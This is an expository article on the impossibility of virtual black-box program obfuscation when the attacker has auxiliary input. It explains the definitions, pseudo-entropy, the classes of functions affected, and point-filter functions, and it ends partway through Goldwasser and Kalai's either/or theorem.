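# Impossibility of virtual black-box obfuscation with auxiliary input

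## What an obfuscator promises to an attacker who already knows something

Program obfuscation rewrites a computer program into a second program that computes the same thing but hides how it does so. Software companies have long done this informally to keep customers from modifying games and other proprietary code, but determined readers have regularly undone it. Cryptographers want a rewriting algorithm, called an obfuscator, with an exact statement of what it hides and a proof that nobody can uncover it without solving a problem that experts believe is intractable. The strongest such statement is virtual black-box (VBB) security, which roughly means that a person who holds the rewritten program can learn from it only what they could learn by running it on inputs of their choice.

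In *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (2001), Boaz Barak and six colleagues defined VBB security and proved that no obfuscator achieves it for every program. Their counterexamples were programs built for the purpose, so it might still have been possible to obfuscate ordinary ones. In *On the Impossibility of Obfuscation with Auxiliary Input* (2005), Goldwasser and Kalai considered attackers who have other information besides the obfuscated program, called auxiliary input, and identified natural classes of functions for which the guarantee then fails. In *The Impossibility of Obfuscation with Auxiliary Input or a Universal Simulator* (2014), Bitansky, Canetti and colleagues showed that if a weaker kind of obfuscation exists, the guarantee fails for every class of functions whose outputs look unpredictable enough.

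### A password checker

A password checker is the simplest program worth hiding. It contains a secret string x, takes a guess y, and outputs 1 if y equals x and 0 otherwise. Cryptographers call this a point function because it is nonzero at only one point. In a naive version, anyone who reads the source code learns the password.

If the password checker were successfully obfuscated, anyone could download and run it, but they would learn no more than they could by typing guesses at a login prompt. Guessing a random 128-bit password is hopeless, so the published program would be safe. But an attacker can find a four-digit PIN in at most ten thousand guesses, and no obfuscator can prevent this, because the program must still accept the right PIN.

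An obfuscator is meant to hide only what a program's outputs don't reveal. *Hopes, fears, and software obfuscation* (Barak, 2016) gives the example of a program that prints its owner's credit card number on input 0. The obfuscated version must still print the number. If the number instead appears in a comment, where it has no effect on any output, a good obfuscator has to remove every trace of it.

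Ran Canetti in 1997 and Hoeteck Wee in 2005 each showed how to obfuscate point functions, the kind of function a password checker computes. Both results relied on strong assumptions about the hardness of certain mathematical problems.

### The three conditions

The formal definition uses circuits to represent programs. A circuit is a fixed network of logic gates that takes a fixed number n of input bits, and its size is the number of gates. Circuits are grouped into classes. For example, the class of password checkers for n-bit passwords contains one circuit for each possible password. Everyone knows the class, and the secret is which circuit the owner picked from it.

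An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some polynomial in n, such as n² or n³. Trying all 2ⁿ passwords is not efficient. A probability is negligible if, as n grows, it shrinks faster than one over any polynomial in n. For example, 2⁻ⁿ is negligible, but 1/n¹⁰ is not. An attacker with a negligible chance of success therefore still has only a negligible chance after polynomially many tries.

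An obfuscator O for a class of circuits has to meet three conditions, which Goldwasser and Kalai take from Barak and colleagues with one small relaxation. First, O(C), the obfuscated version of a circuit C, computes the same function as C, except with negligible probability over O's random choices. (The 2001 definition allowed no exceptions.) Second, O(C) is at most polynomially larger than C. Without this condition the problem would be trivial, because an obfuscator could write out the complete table of inputs and outputs. The table contains no trace of the original code, and an attacker who has time to look up only a few of its 2ⁿ lines is in effect just making queries. The impossibility proofs depend heavily on the size condition, since the attacks of 2005 and 2014 use almost nothing about the obfuscated program except that it works and is short.

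The third condition is VBB security. For every efficient attacker A there is an efficient simulator S and a negligible function μ such that, for every n, every circuit C in the class with n input bits, and every yes-or-no property π of C,

| Pr[A(O(C)) = π(C)] − Pr[S^C(1ⁿ) = π(C)] | < μ(n).

The first probability is the attacker's chance of getting the property π right after studying the obfuscated code, and the second is the simulator's chance. The property can be anything with a yes-or-no answer, such as whether the password begins with a 1. The superscript in S^C means that the simulator has query access to C, so it can submit inputs and read the outputs but can't see the gates. The 1ⁿ is the conventional way to give it the input length.

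We use the simulator only to measure what the code gives away; it takes no part in a real attack. If some S that can only make queries does as well as A, then having the code did not help A, at least for answering π. The attacker is chosen first, and the simulator may be tailored to that attacker. This order matters here and will matter more below.

Restricting the attacker to yes-or-no properties weakens the definition only slightly, because an attacker who could recover a whole key could also report its first bit. Without the restriction, the definition would be too strong, since an attacker could print the obfuscated program it holds, and query access to an unfamiliar function generally does not help produce a short program for it. In 2000, before the work of Barak and colleagues, Satoshi Hada studied a black-box definition that did not limit the attacker to one bit, and he obtained a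 negative result for an important class of functions.

Goldwasser and Kalai also define a weak obfuscator, which tolerates a small gap between attacker and simulator. For any polynomial p fixed in advance, the gap need only stay below 1/p(n), and the simulator may depend on p as well as on A. All the positive results they knew of in the plain model, where no party has access to an idealised random function, met only this weaker standard. The negative results of 2001 and 2005 apply to weak obfuscators too.

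### Why no obfuscator works for every program

Barak and colleagues defeated the general-purpose obfuscator by joining a point function to a tester, a second function that accepts any program agreeing with the first at its secret point. Block (2026), in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation*, a set of lecture slides, compresses the argument into a single program. Choose three random n-bit strings α, β and γ and keep them secret. The program P works as follows:

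- on input α, it outputs β;
- on any input that is itself the code of a program which outputs β when run on α, it outputs γ;
- on everything else, it outputs a blank.

The first line is the point function, which returns a string where the password checker returned a single bit. The second line is the tester.

Someone who can only query P gets a blank unless they submit either α or a program that outputs β on α, and they know neither string. Each query has at most a 2⁻ⁿ chance of succeeding in the first way and at most a 2⁻ⁿ chance in the second, so the chance that any of q queries returns something other than a blank is at most 2q/2ⁿ. For n = 128 and about a trillion queries, this is roughly 2⁻⁸⁷.

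An attacker who is given the obfuscated program P′ can run it on itself. Since P′ computes the same function as P, it outputs β on α, so the tester accepts it and outputs γ. The attacker now knows the first bit of γ for certain without understanding any of the code, while a simulator with only query access can guess that bit with probability little better than one half. The gap of about one half is far from negligible. The attack relies only on P′ computing the same function as P, so it works against every obfuscator.

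A circuit can't take its own description as input, because its input length is fixed and the description is too long to fit. Block's slides avoid this problem by using fully homomorphic encryption, which lets anyone compute on encrypted data without decrypting it. The modified circuit outputs an encryption of α on input 0, outputs β on input α, and outputs γ on any ciphertext that decrypts to β. The attacker queries the obfuscated circuit on 0 to get the encryption of α, runs the circuit gate by gate on that ciphertext to get an encryption of β, and feeds the result back in to get γ. Someone with only query access can't do the middle step, because computing under encryption requires the circuit's gates. Barak and colleagues needed only the weaker assumption that one-way functions exist, which are functions that are easy to compute and hard to reverse.

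In an informal essay on what the result means, Barak points out that the counterexample also rules out a much weaker goal. No obfuscator can guarantee, for every program that is hard to learn from its behaviour, that an attacker cannot reconstruct the source code.

P, however, is a contrived program whose only purpose is to defeat obfuscators. Barak and colleagues also built the same trick into specially made encryption schemes, signature schemes and other cryptographic functions, so belonging to one of these classes does not guarantee that a function is safe to obfuscate. This leaves open whether the encryption and signature schemes that people actually use can have VBB obfuscations. Since there were already positive results for point functions, it was reasonable in 2004 to think that most useful programs might be safe to obfuscate and that the failures were unusual exceptions.

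### An assistant with two programs

The definition so far covers an attacker who has no information beyond the obfuscated program. Goldwasser and Kalai thought this unrealistic for essentially any use of obfuscation, and gave the example of an office assistant.

Alice has a secret decryption key SK. She wants her assistant Bob to be able to read her encrypted mail about travel, but no other mail. So she writes a program that decrypts a message with SK and outputs the text only if it begins with "subject:travel", and she gives Bob an obfuscated copy. Barak's survey describes a similar program, for a colleague who must handle one urgent project while the mailbox's owner is on holiday. A month later, Alice wants Bob to handle recruiting as well, so she gives him a second obfuscated program, identical except that it checks for "subject:recruiting".

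Bob now holds two programs that contain the same key, SK. VBB security of each program only covers an attacker who has that program and nothing else, but Bob has both. He might be able to recover SK from the pair even if each program is harmless alone. Alice needs a guarantee that any yes-or-no fact Bob can work out from the two obfuscated programs is one he could also work out from one of them plus query access to the other.

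Goldwasser and Kalai therefore add a string z to the definition. It stands for whatever else the attacker has, and the simulator receives it too. In the first version z may depend on the particular function that the obfuscator is hiding, as Bob's other program does, since both contain SK. An obfuscator is secure with dependent auxiliary input if for every efficient attacker A there is an efficient simulator S and a negligible μ such that, for every n, every circuit C in the class, every z of polynomial length, and every yes-or-no property π,

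| Pr[A(O(C), z) = π(C, z)] − Pr[S^C(1ⁿ, z) = π(C, z)] | < μ(n).

The "for every" and "there is" clauses can be read as a sequence of moves. Someone proposes an attacker, and the defender of the obfuscator answers with a simulator. Then an opponent who knows everything picks the circuit and, with that circuit in full view, picks z. The opponent may choose another program with the same key, half of the key, an encryption of the key, or something that would never arise in practice. The same simulator has to work for all of these choices.

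Some applications are designed to avoid this severe test. In Goldwasser and Kalai's second example, Alice lets her assistant Bob sign documents on her behalf if they begin with "subject:personal". She gives him an obfuscated signing program containing her key SK1. Bob also works for Carol, who gives him an obfuscated program that uses her own key SK2 to sign documents beginning with "subject:student affairs". Alice and Carol generated their keys separately, so Alice's program is unrelated to Carol's. Carol would still want to know that having Alice's program doesn't help Bob attack hers.

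The second definition captures this by changing the order of the moves. The attacker and the simulator come first, as before. Then the opponent fixes z, knowing the class of circuits but not which one the owner will use. Only then does a random draw select C from the class. An obfuscator is secure with independent auxiliary input if for every efficient A there is an efficient S and a negligible μ such that, for every n, every z of polynomial length and every π,

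| Pr[A(O(C), z) = π(C, z)] − Pr[S^C(1ⁿ, z) = π(C, z)] | < μ(n), with C drawn at random.

The formula is the same, but each probability is now taken over the random choice of C as well as the coin tosses of the obfuscator, the attacker and the simulator. The simulator may therefore fail on a few circuits.

"Independent" has a meaning here only because the circuit is drawn at random. For a fixed circuit, z could be any string, including one that contains the circuit's key, and there is no sensible way to call that string unrelated to the circuit. If the key is drawn at random after z is fixed, z contains the right key with only negligible probability. Bitansky and colleagues give this as their reason for stating the independent version only on average. They also use a hybrid, called average-case security with dependent auxiliary input, in which the circuit is random but z may still depend on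 it.

Averaging loses little in practice, because whoever sets up an encryption or signature scheme generates the key at random, and choosing a random key is choosing a random member of the class. The second definition is still a weaker guarantee than the first, because the opponent knows less and the simulator may sometimes fail. Ruling out the weaker guarantee gives a stronger impossibility theorem, since an obfuscator that cannot meet it cannot meet the stronger one either. A failure with independent auxiliary input means that a string somebody could have published before the owner generated a key is enough to make the obfuscated program leak.

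### What counts as a leak

The simulator also receives z, which people who argue from these theorems sometimes overlook. Suppose z is Alice's decryption key. Bob can then read all her mail, but he doesn't need the obfuscated program to do it. The simulator has the same key and can read her mail too, so the two probabilities in the formula agree and the obfuscator passes the test, even though Alice's mail is exposed. Similarly, if z narrows a password down to a thousand candidates, the attacker can find the password, but so can the simulator, with at most a thousand queries to the checker.

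VBB security fails only if the obfuscated code and z together reveal some fact that z and query access do not, so an attacker who already knew something and then learned the secret has not necessarily broken it. Anyone assessing a claimed break has to check both what the code and z reveal and what z and query access reveal. The second check is harder because it requires showing that every efficient method based on queries fails.

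The idea of giving the same extra string to both sides came from zero-knowledge proofs, in which one party convinces another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In those proofs, z is what the second party remembers from earlier conversations. Without z, researchers could not prove that running two such proofs in a row is safe, even when each one is safe alone. By 2005, hardly anyone distinguished between zero knowledge and zero knowledge with auxiliary input.

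Bitansky and colleagues show how the same need arises for obfuscation. Suppose one message in a zero-knowledge protocol is an obfuscated program. To prove the protocol secure, a cryptographer would like to treat the recipient as an attacker on the obfuscator and use the simulator that VBB security guarantees. But the recipient also has the other messages and knows the statement being proved, and its behavior may depend on all of them, so the simulator must also accept this information as input. If the obfuscated program depends on the other messages or the statement, the proof needs the dependent version of security. Otherwise, the independent version is enough.

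### Why z cannot simply go inside the attacker

One objection to the independent definition is that it seems to add nothing to ordinary VBB security. In this branch of cryptography, an attacker's code may include a fixed string for each input length. An independent z is such a string, since it is fixed before the circuit is chosen, so it could be written into the attacker's code. Ordinary VBB security covers every attacker, so it would seem to cover this one, and any impossibility result with independent auxiliary input would then refute ordinary VBB security as well.

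Goldwasser and Kalai address the objection in a footnote. The answer depends on whether the simulator is chosen before or after z. Under the ordinary definition, the simulator is chosen after the attacker. If z is part of the attacker's code, the simulator can be designed around that particular z and contain anything z determines, including things that would take a billion years to compute from z. Under the definition with auxiliary input, the defender must choose the simulator before z appears. The simulator then receives z as input and has only polynomial time to use it.

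They describe a kind of auxiliary input z for which this distinction matters. Some fact π is easy to compute from z and an obfuscation of C, but hard to compute from z and only queries to C. It becomes easy again if the attacker with queries also has a value s, which z determines but nobody can extract from z efficiently. One can picture z as a sealed device with a key s inside. An attacker who has a working program for C can put it through the device and read off π, whereas an attacker with only queries has nothing to put in. Someone who knew s could do the device's calculation by hand, using only queries. For such a z, security with independent auxiliary input fails, but ordinary VBB security can survive because the simulator for an attacker with z built in can also have s built in.

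The auxiliary inputs in Goldwasser and Kalai's impossibility proofs are all of this form. Their theorems therefore contradict the claim that VBB security for a natural function persists when the attacker has auxiliary input, but they are consistent with the function having ordinary VBB security, where the attacker has none. Bitansky and colleagues later used what they call a universal simulator to connect this distinction to how one finds the simulator for a given attacker.

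### Four tools for building a harmful z

To prove that a guarantee fails for some z, one has to exhibit the z. Bitansky and colleagues build theirs from four cryptographic tools.

A pseudorandom function, or PRF, is a function with a secret key whose outputs look random to any efficient observer who can only query it. A bank might use one to turn account numbers into 128-bit codes. The bank can recompute any code with the key, but a customer who has seen a million codes still cannot tell the next one from a random string.

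A puncturable PRF lets the key's owner make a punctured key for one chosen input. The punctured key gives the right value at every other input, but the true value at the chosen input looks random even to someone holding the punctured key. For example, the bank could give a contractor a key that produces the code for every account except number 17, and the contractor would know no more than a stranger about that account's code.

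The standard PRF of Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali (1986) can be punctured in this way. The key is the value at the root of a binary tree. A public rule turns the value at each node into two new values, one for each branch, and the output for an input such as 101 is the value reached by going right, left, right. To puncture the key at 101, its owner discards the root and gives out the values at nodes 0, 11 and 100. Anyone with these three values can compute the outputs for the other seven three-bit inputs, but not for 101, because none of the three nodes leads to 101 and the rule cannot feasibly be reversed.

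Witness encryption encrypts a message under a mathematical statement instead of a person's key. Garg, Gentry, Sahai and Waters proposed it in 2013 in *Witness Encryption and its Applications*, which gives the example of a newspaper crossword. Anyone who has a solution can read the message, and the sender need not know the solution or whether one exists. Such a solution, or more generally any proof of the statement that a computer can check quickly, is called a witness. If the statement is false, meaning the crossword has no solution, no efficient attacker can tell which of two equally long messages was encrypted. The basic definition guarantees nothing when a solution exists, even if it is very hard to find.

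The 2014 results depend on indistinguishability obfuscation (iO), which is weaker than VBB obfuscation. It keeps the conditions on function and size but replaces VBB security with the requirement that if two programs have the same size and compute the same function, no efficient observer can tell their obfuscations apart. For example, suppose one program squares x + 1 and another computes x² + 2x + 1, and they are padded to equal length. Given an obfuscation of one of them, no efficient observer can tell which formula the original program used.

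VBB security implies indistinguishability obfuscation (iO), but it is far from clear that the reverse holds. Barak's survey illustrates the difficulty with the mail-filtering program. To show that iO protects the key inside it, one would like to find another program that does the same filtering without exposing the key, but if Alice had such a program, she could have used it in the first place. Yet iO has turned out to be very useful. Bitansky and colleagues note that it is in one sense the best possible obfuscation, because every indistinguishability obfuscator hides whatever any obfuscator can hide.

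Indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) also yields witness encryption, by a short proof typical of those that use iO. To encrypt a bit to a statement, the sender obfuscates a program that contains the bit and outputs it only when given a valid witness. If the statement is false, no valid witness exists, so the program outputs nothing on every input, whether the bit is 0 or 1. The two versions of the program therefore compute the same function, and iO makes their obfuscations indistinguishable.

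For years nobody knew whether iO was possible. Researchers proposed several constructions from 2013 on, and others broke a number of them. Then Jain, Lin and Sahai (2020), in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions*, derived iO for all polynomial-size circuits from four assumptions that cryptographers had studied for other reasons. A large quantum computer could break one of the four, which concerns a type of algebraic group. As of December 2025, nobody knew whether any iO could withstand quantum computers. Branco, Jain and Srinivasan (2025) observed that month that all the candidates based on lattices, the usual source of quantum-resistant cryptography, rest on new and non-standard assumptions, many of them already broken.

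None of these constructions is practical. Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin estimates in *Obfuscation (Part II)* (2026) that the mainstream ones would take longer than the lifetime of the universe to run, and that a faster design called diamond iO, which relies on less tested assumptions, is still infeasible. The impossibility theorems apply anyway, because "efficient" in the definitions means polynomial time, however large the polynomial. Anything that strengthens the case that iO exists therefore also strengthens the case that VBB security with auxiliary input is impossible for every class of functions that the 2014 theorems cover.

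## How to test whether a class of functions is affected

The 2005 and 2014 theorems depend on how unpredictable a function's outputs are. If a manageable number of outputs contain more unpredictability than a short program could store, nobody can use queries alone to build a short program that produces them. But an obfuscated program is short and produces all of those outputs, so it gives its holder something that efficient querying could not. Cryptographers measure this unpredictability with pseudo-entropy, which builds on a simpler quantity called min-entropy.

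### Min-entropy

A random value has min-entropy p if its most likely outcome has probability 2⁻ᵖ. A fair coin has min-entropy 1, and a uniformly random 100-bit string has min-entropy 100. If one user in 64 chooses the password "123456" and no other password is more common, then a random user's password has min-entropy 6, however varied the remaining passwords are.

The more familiar Shannon entropy would give the wrong answer here because it averages over all outcomes. Suppose a device prints 20,000 zeros half of the time and 20,000 random bits the other half. Its Shannon entropy is about 10,000 bits, yet a tiny program that prints zeros reproduces its output half of the time. Its min-entropy is about 1 bit, which is a much better guide to how easily a short program can match the device.

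### Pseudo-entropy of a class

The outputs of a function with a 128-bit key can never have more than 128 bits of true entropy, however many you collect, because the key determines all of them. But a million outputs may look entirely random to an efficient observer who can't find the key. Pseudo-entropy is the amount of min-entropy that the outputs appear to have to such an observer.

Goldwasser and Kalai define it for a class of circuits. The class has pseudo-entropy at least p(n) if, for every n, there is a set I of polynomially many n-bit inputs and, for every circuit C in the class, a random list Y of replacement values, one for each input in I, such that:

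- Y has min-entropy at least p(n);
- when C is drawn at random from the class, no efficient observer can tell the true values of C on I from Y, except with negligible advantage.

The class has super-polynomial pseudo-entropy if this holds for every polynomial p. The set I has to grow with p, because a fixed number of outputs of fixed length can hold only a limited number of bits.

This requirement is much weaker than pseudorandomness, because the values need to look unpredictable only on I, and even there they need not look uniformly random. Suppose a bank's program returns 0 for closed accounts and, for open ones, the letters "REF" followed by digits computed with a PRF. Most of its outputs might be zeros, and the rest all start with the same three letters. If the list of open accounts is public and long enough, the class still has super-polynomial pseudo-entropy, because I can consist of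 open accounts.

The replacement values may depend on C. This matters for functions such as digital signatures, where anyone with the public verification key can check an output. A random string would fail the check, so the replacement for a signature has to be another valid signature under the same key.

The definitions of 2005 and 2014 differ in what the observer, usually called a distinguisher, may query. Goldwasser and Kalai give the distinguisher a list, which is either Y or the true values of C on I. It may also query C, but any query inside I returns an error symbol. Bitansky and colleagues give it no list but let it query a sealed box on any input. The box contains either C or C with its values on I replaced by Y.

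The two versions are equivalent. A distinguisher with the box can build the list by querying every input in I, since there are only polynomially many. A distinguisher with the list can imitate the box by answering queries in I from the list and passing the others on to C. The 2014 version is more convenient in proofs because a VBB simulator may query any input, and the proof can replace C's answers on I without restricting the simulator.

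In *More on the Impossibility of Virtual-Black-Box Obfuscation with Auxiliary Input* (2013), an earlier version of the 2014 work, Bitansky, Canetti and colleagues used a single input x. They called a function pseudo-entropic if someone who can query it everywhere except at x cannot tell its value at x from a random value with some real entropy. One value is too short for the counting argument below, because a program that just prints the value is barely longer than the value itself. With many inputs, the list of values can be longer than the program that computes them.

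### Short programs and long lists

In Goldwasser and Kalai's proofs, the obfuscated program O(C) is a small program that agrees with C on every input in I. Someone with only query access to C cannot efficiently produce such a program, even though they can learn C's value on every input in I by querying it.

"Small" here means no longer than the obfuscated program, so the pseudo-entropy has to exceed every polynomial. An obfuscator may lengthen a program by any polynomial factor, and an impossibility theorem has to cover all obfuscators. The proof therefore starts with an obfuscator whose output is m bits long, then picks I large enough for the values to have more than m bits of min-entropy. If the obfuscated program were ten gigabytes (80 billion bits) long and each output had 128 bits, the set I would have to contain just over 625 million inputs. The required size of I is still polynomial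 whenever m is.

The first half of the contrast follows directly from the requirement that an obfuscator preserve the function and keep the program short. The second half follows from counting programs.

Suppose an obfuscator's output is always exactly 10,000 bits long. Let the function have 100-bit outputs, and let I contain 101 inputs, so that the values on I total 10,100 bits. Imagine for the moment that all these bits are uniformly random. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ strings of 10,000 bits, and each of them, read as a program, produces at most one list of values on I. There are 2¹⁰¹⁰⁰ equally likely lists. The chance that any 10,000-bit program at all reproduces the random list is therefore at most

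2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ / 2¹⁰¹⁰⁰ = 2⁻¹⁰⁰,

which is less than one in 10³⁰. Unlimited computing power would not help, because in all but this tiny fraction of cases the program does not exist.

The same calculation works for non-uniform values with enough min-entropy. If the list of values has min-entropy m + n, each possible list has probability at most 2⁻⁽ᵐ⁺ⁿ⁾. Programs of m bits can produce at most 2ᵐ lists, so the chance that one of them produces the actual list is at most 2⁻ⁿ. Bitansky and colleagues use this margin of n bits, which makes the chance negligible.

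For the real function, counting alone is not enough, because short programs for its values do exist, including C and O(C). The proof must show that nobody can find such a program efficiently from queries, and it uses the distinguisher to do this.

Suppose an efficient method that can only query C produces, with probability 1/1000, a 10,000-bit program that agrees with C on all of I. A distinguisher could run this method on the sealed box, then compare the box and the new program on the 101 inputs in I. If all the values match, the distinguisher accepts the box as genuine. This happens with probability 1/1000 when the box contains C, but with probability at most 2⁻¹⁰⁰ when the values on I are random replacements, because then a matching program almost never exists. The distinguisher could therefore tell the two boxes apart, which contradicts the assumption that the class has high pseudo-entropy,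 so no such method exists.

Someone with query access can still write the 101 values in a table, but the table takes 10,100 bits, which is 100 too many. No efficient method can shorten it enough with more than a negligible chance of success.

To break VBB security, an attacker has to answer a yes-or-no question, and having a small program does not by itself do that. The attacks therefore use an auxiliary input that reveals one secret bit to anyone who can supply a small program with the right values on I.

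### Classes that pass

Every class of PRFs has super-polynomial pseudo-entropy. I can be any sufficiently long list of inputs, such as the first p(n) strings in numerical order, and Y can be uniformly random values. An efficient observer cannot tell a PRF with a random key from a truly random function. It also cannot tell a truly random function from a PRF whose values on I have been overwritten with random ones. Otherwise, it could distinguish the original PRF from a truly random function by overwriting the values on I in whichever function it was given. The observer therefore cannot tell the original PRF from the overwritten one.

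Signature schemes take more work because many are randomised. The signer makes random choices for each signature, so the same message can have many valid signatures. Goldwasser and Kalai require only that, for every message and every signing key, the signature has min-entropy at least 1, meaning that no single signature comes up more than half of the time.

A circuit always gives the same output for the same input, so an obfuscated program for randomised signing needs a source of coins. The usual solution is to add a second secret, a PRF key s. To sign a message M, the program applies the PRF to M and uses the result as its coins. The signatures look freshly randomised to an outsider, although signing the same message twice gives the same signature.

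To show that the class has pseudo-entropy at least p(n), Goldwasser and Kalai choose any p(n) messages as the set I. They replace each message's signature with a new signature on the same message, made with the same signing key but with truly random coins. No particular replacement has probability above one half, and the replacements are independent, so any particular list of them has probability at most 2^(-p(n)), which means the list has min-entropy at least p(n).

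The replacements differ from the program's own signatures only in where the coins came from, and an efficient observer can't tell the two apart. If an observer could, anyone could distinguish a PRF from a truly random function by generating a signing key, using the unknown function to supply the coins, and letting the observer examine the resulting signatures. This would contradict the definition of a PRF. The argument works for every polynomial p, so the class has super-polynomial pseudo-entropy.

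For a 10,000-bit obfuscated program, 10,100 messages would be enough even if each signature contributed only one bit of min-entropy, or 40 messages if each contributed 256 bits.

All the entropy comes from the coins, and the proof doesn't require signatures to be hard to forge. The same reasoning therefore covers any randomised algorithm whose coins come from a secret PRF, provided each output has at least one bit of min-entropy.

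Encryption is the other main case. A secure encryption scheme has to be randomised, because otherwise an eavesdropper could notice when somebody sends the same message twice. If the program gets its random coins by applying a secret PRF to the message, the replacement values are new encryptions of the same messages under the same key. Goldwasser and Kalai state the result for both secret-key and public-key encryption. In the public-key case anyone can already encrypt, so the obfuscated program has to hide only the PRF key used to generate its coins.

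Unlike the specially built examples of 2001, these classes include every PRF and every signature or encryption scheme of the kinds just described, even those designed without obfuscation in mind. But the result for them is weaker because it concerns only attackers with auxiliary input.

### Classes that fail

Point functions, such as password checkers, fail the test because almost all their values are 0. The set I has to be fixed before the owner picks a password. If passwords are random 128-bit strings and I contains a million inputs, the chance that I includes the password is about 2⁻¹⁰⁸, so the true values on I are almost certainly all zeros. A distinguisher could use a 1 to detect replaced values, so the replacements must also be almost always all zeros, and their min-entropy is close to 0. The counting argument doesn't rule out a short program either, since one that always outputs 0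 is very short and almost certainly agrees with the password checker on I.

The same holds for evasive functions, a much larger group. *Obfuscation for Evasive Functions* (Barak, Bitansky and colleagues, 2014) calls a class evasive if, for every fixed input, a randomly chosen member outputs 0 except with negligible probability. The paper's motivating example is a software patch. A publisher discovers that certain rare inputs make its program misbehave, and releases a patch that outputs 1 on them. Anyone who could read the patch could extract the dangerous inputs and use them against unpatched computers. Someone who can't read it has almost no chance of guessing such an input, so it makes sense to treat the patch as an evasive function. Its values on any fixed I are then almost certainly all 0.

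Functions that someone can learn completely from queries also fail the test. Suppose the secret is an n-bit string a, and the function returns whether a and an n-bit input x both have a 1 in an odd or even number of positions. Querying the n inputs that contain a single 1 reveals a, one bit at a time. A distinguisher can make these queries to the sealed box and then check whether the recovered string predicts the box's values on I. Any replacement values would have to pass this check almost every time, so n bits would almost always be enough to describe them. By the counting argument, their min-entropy cannot be much more than n.

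Barak, Goldreich and colleagues (2010), in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs*, the full version of the 2001 paper, point out that classes of functions that can be learned from queries are trivial to obfuscate. The obfuscator can run the learning algorithm on the function and publish the program it produces. That program contains only what the queries revealed, so it meets the VBB definition but protects nothing from a determined user. Wee (2005), in *On Obfuscating Point Functions*, showed that if the attacker may output many bits instead of answering a yes-or-no question, these learnable functions are the only ones that can be obfuscated.

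A function that is hard to compute can also fail the test if its values are easy to check. Suppose a signature scheme gives every message exactly one valid signature, and the signing program also prints its public verification key on request. Nobody can predict the signature on a new message, but a distinguisher can check every value on I against the verification key and will notice any replacement that differs from the true signature. The replacements must therefore almost always equal the true values, so they have essentially no min-entropy.

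Goldwasser and Kalai mention functions of this kind in a footnote to explain why one of their theorems lists unpredictability and pseudo-entropy as separate conditions. It may still be impossible to compress a long list of these signatures efficiently, but the counting argument can't prove it because it needs replacement values with high min-entropy, and there are none.

### What failing the test means

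If a class fails the test, the pseudo-entropy theorems do not apply to it, but this is not evidence that it can be safely obfuscated. Barak, Bitansky and colleagues give an evasive class that has no VBB obfuscator even when the attacker has no auxiliary input. They start with the unobfuscatable circuits of 2001, where an attacker can extract a secret s from any working copy of the circuit but not from queries alone. They then add a password α to each circuit, so that the new circuit gives the original's output if part of its input equals α and outputs 0 otherwise.

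When the password α is random, any fixed input almost certainly contains the wrong password, so the class is evasive. But the standard VBB definition covers every circuit in the class, including those where α is all zeros. An attacker who knows this can enter the zeros, get a working copy of the old circuit and recover s, while a simulator limited to queries cannot recover s. This rules out an obfuscator that is secure for every circuit in the class. It leaves open whether one could be secure for a randomly chosen circuit.

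Decryption programs are a more practical example. Many encryption schemes reject any ciphertext that was not made with the right key, so a fixed list of strings chosen before the key will almost certainly produce only error messages. The decryption programs of these schemes therefore fail the test for the same reason as password checkers. However, a separate theorem by Goldwasser and Kalai covers the decryption programs of every secure encryption scheme. It states that either these programs cannot be obfuscated with dependent auxiliary input, or the same is true of certain functions that reveal a secret bit only to someone who supplies a witness for a public statement. Alice's mail filter contains a decryption program, so the pseudo-entropy test alone is not enough to assess it.

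### A procedure

Suppose a software company wants to publish an obfuscated program that turns a customer's name into an activation code. To find out whether the pseudo-entropy theorems apply, one can proceed as follows:

1. **Name the class.** Pseudo-entropy belongs to the whole collection of programs from which the owner picks one. Here the class contains one code generator for each possible key, and everyone knows the design they share.
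2. **Name the secret.** This is whatever the owner draws at random, in this case a PRF key. One should also note anything else the program outputs that depends on the secret, such as a verification key, because the observer can use it.
3. **Choose I.** The inputs have to be fixed before the secret is drawn, and there must be a way to add more of them until their values could outgrow a program of any polynomial length. The names "customer 1", "customer 2" and so on will do.
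4. **Ask what an efficient observer could predict or check.** The observer may query the program on any other names. If the codes on I still look as though each contained at least one fresh random bit, the class passes.

The activation codes pass the test because a customer who has seen a thousand of them can't predict the next. If the program also printed a verification key, and each name had exactly one valid code, the observer could check every code and the class would fail.

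## The attack when the extra information depends on the hidden function

In 2005, Goldwasser and Kalai built the auxiliary input for such an attack from a kind of program they called a point-filter function. In 2013, witness encryption provided a simpler way to build it.

The example throughout is C, the software company's generator of activation codes. C is a PRF with 100-bit outputs, and its obfuscated version O(C) is 10,000 bits long. The set I contains 101 customer names, so their codes total 10,100 bits.

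### Point-filter functions

A point-filter function has a public statement x and a secret bit b. It takes a string w as input and checks whether w is a witness for x:

δ(w) = (x, b) if w is a witness for x, and δ(w) = x otherwise.

Goldwasser and Kalai give two examples. In one, x is the verification key of a signature scheme, and the function outputs b when given a valid signature under that key. In the other, x is a logical formula, and a witness is an assignment of true or false to its variables that makes the formula true.

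An NP language is a set of true statements whose proofs, called witnesses, a computer can check quickly. The language of satisfiable formulas is NP-complete, meaning that a standard procedure translates any NP statement into a formula that is satisfiable exactly when the statement is true. The usual translations also convert the witnesses, so a tool that works for formulas works for every NP statement.

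Point-filter functions differ from point functions in two ways. A point function, such as a password checker, accepts only one string, while a point-filter function accepts any solution to a formula, which can have exponentially many. The formula is also public, so anyone can try to solve it, whereas a password checker gives the public no hint of the string it accepts.

### The either/or theorem

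The attack on the code generator uses the statement "some program of at most 10,000 bits produces these 101 codes for these 101 customers". Any such program is a witness. The auxiliary input z is a point-filter function for this statement, with a random secret bit b. O(C) is a witness because it is short enough and produces the right codes, so when the attacker runs z on O(C), z returns b.

The simulator has only query access to C, so it has no efficient way to find a witness, but it may not need one because it receives z as a string and can read its code. In a straightforward implementation, b appears in that code as a constant that the program prints after a successful check. The simulator can look it up and do as well as the attacker, so the attack doesn't break VBB security. Goldwasser and Kalai therefore had to obfuscate the point-filter function too, so that its code would reveal b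 only to someone with a witness.

Their proof needs an obfuscator for point-filter functions, and nobody knew whether one existed. The result, their Theorem 10, is that at least one of the following is true:

- For every NP-complete language, the class of point-filter functions has no obfuscator that is secure with dependent auxiliary input.
- No class with super-polynomial pseudo-entropy has an obfuscator that is secure with dependent auxiliary input.

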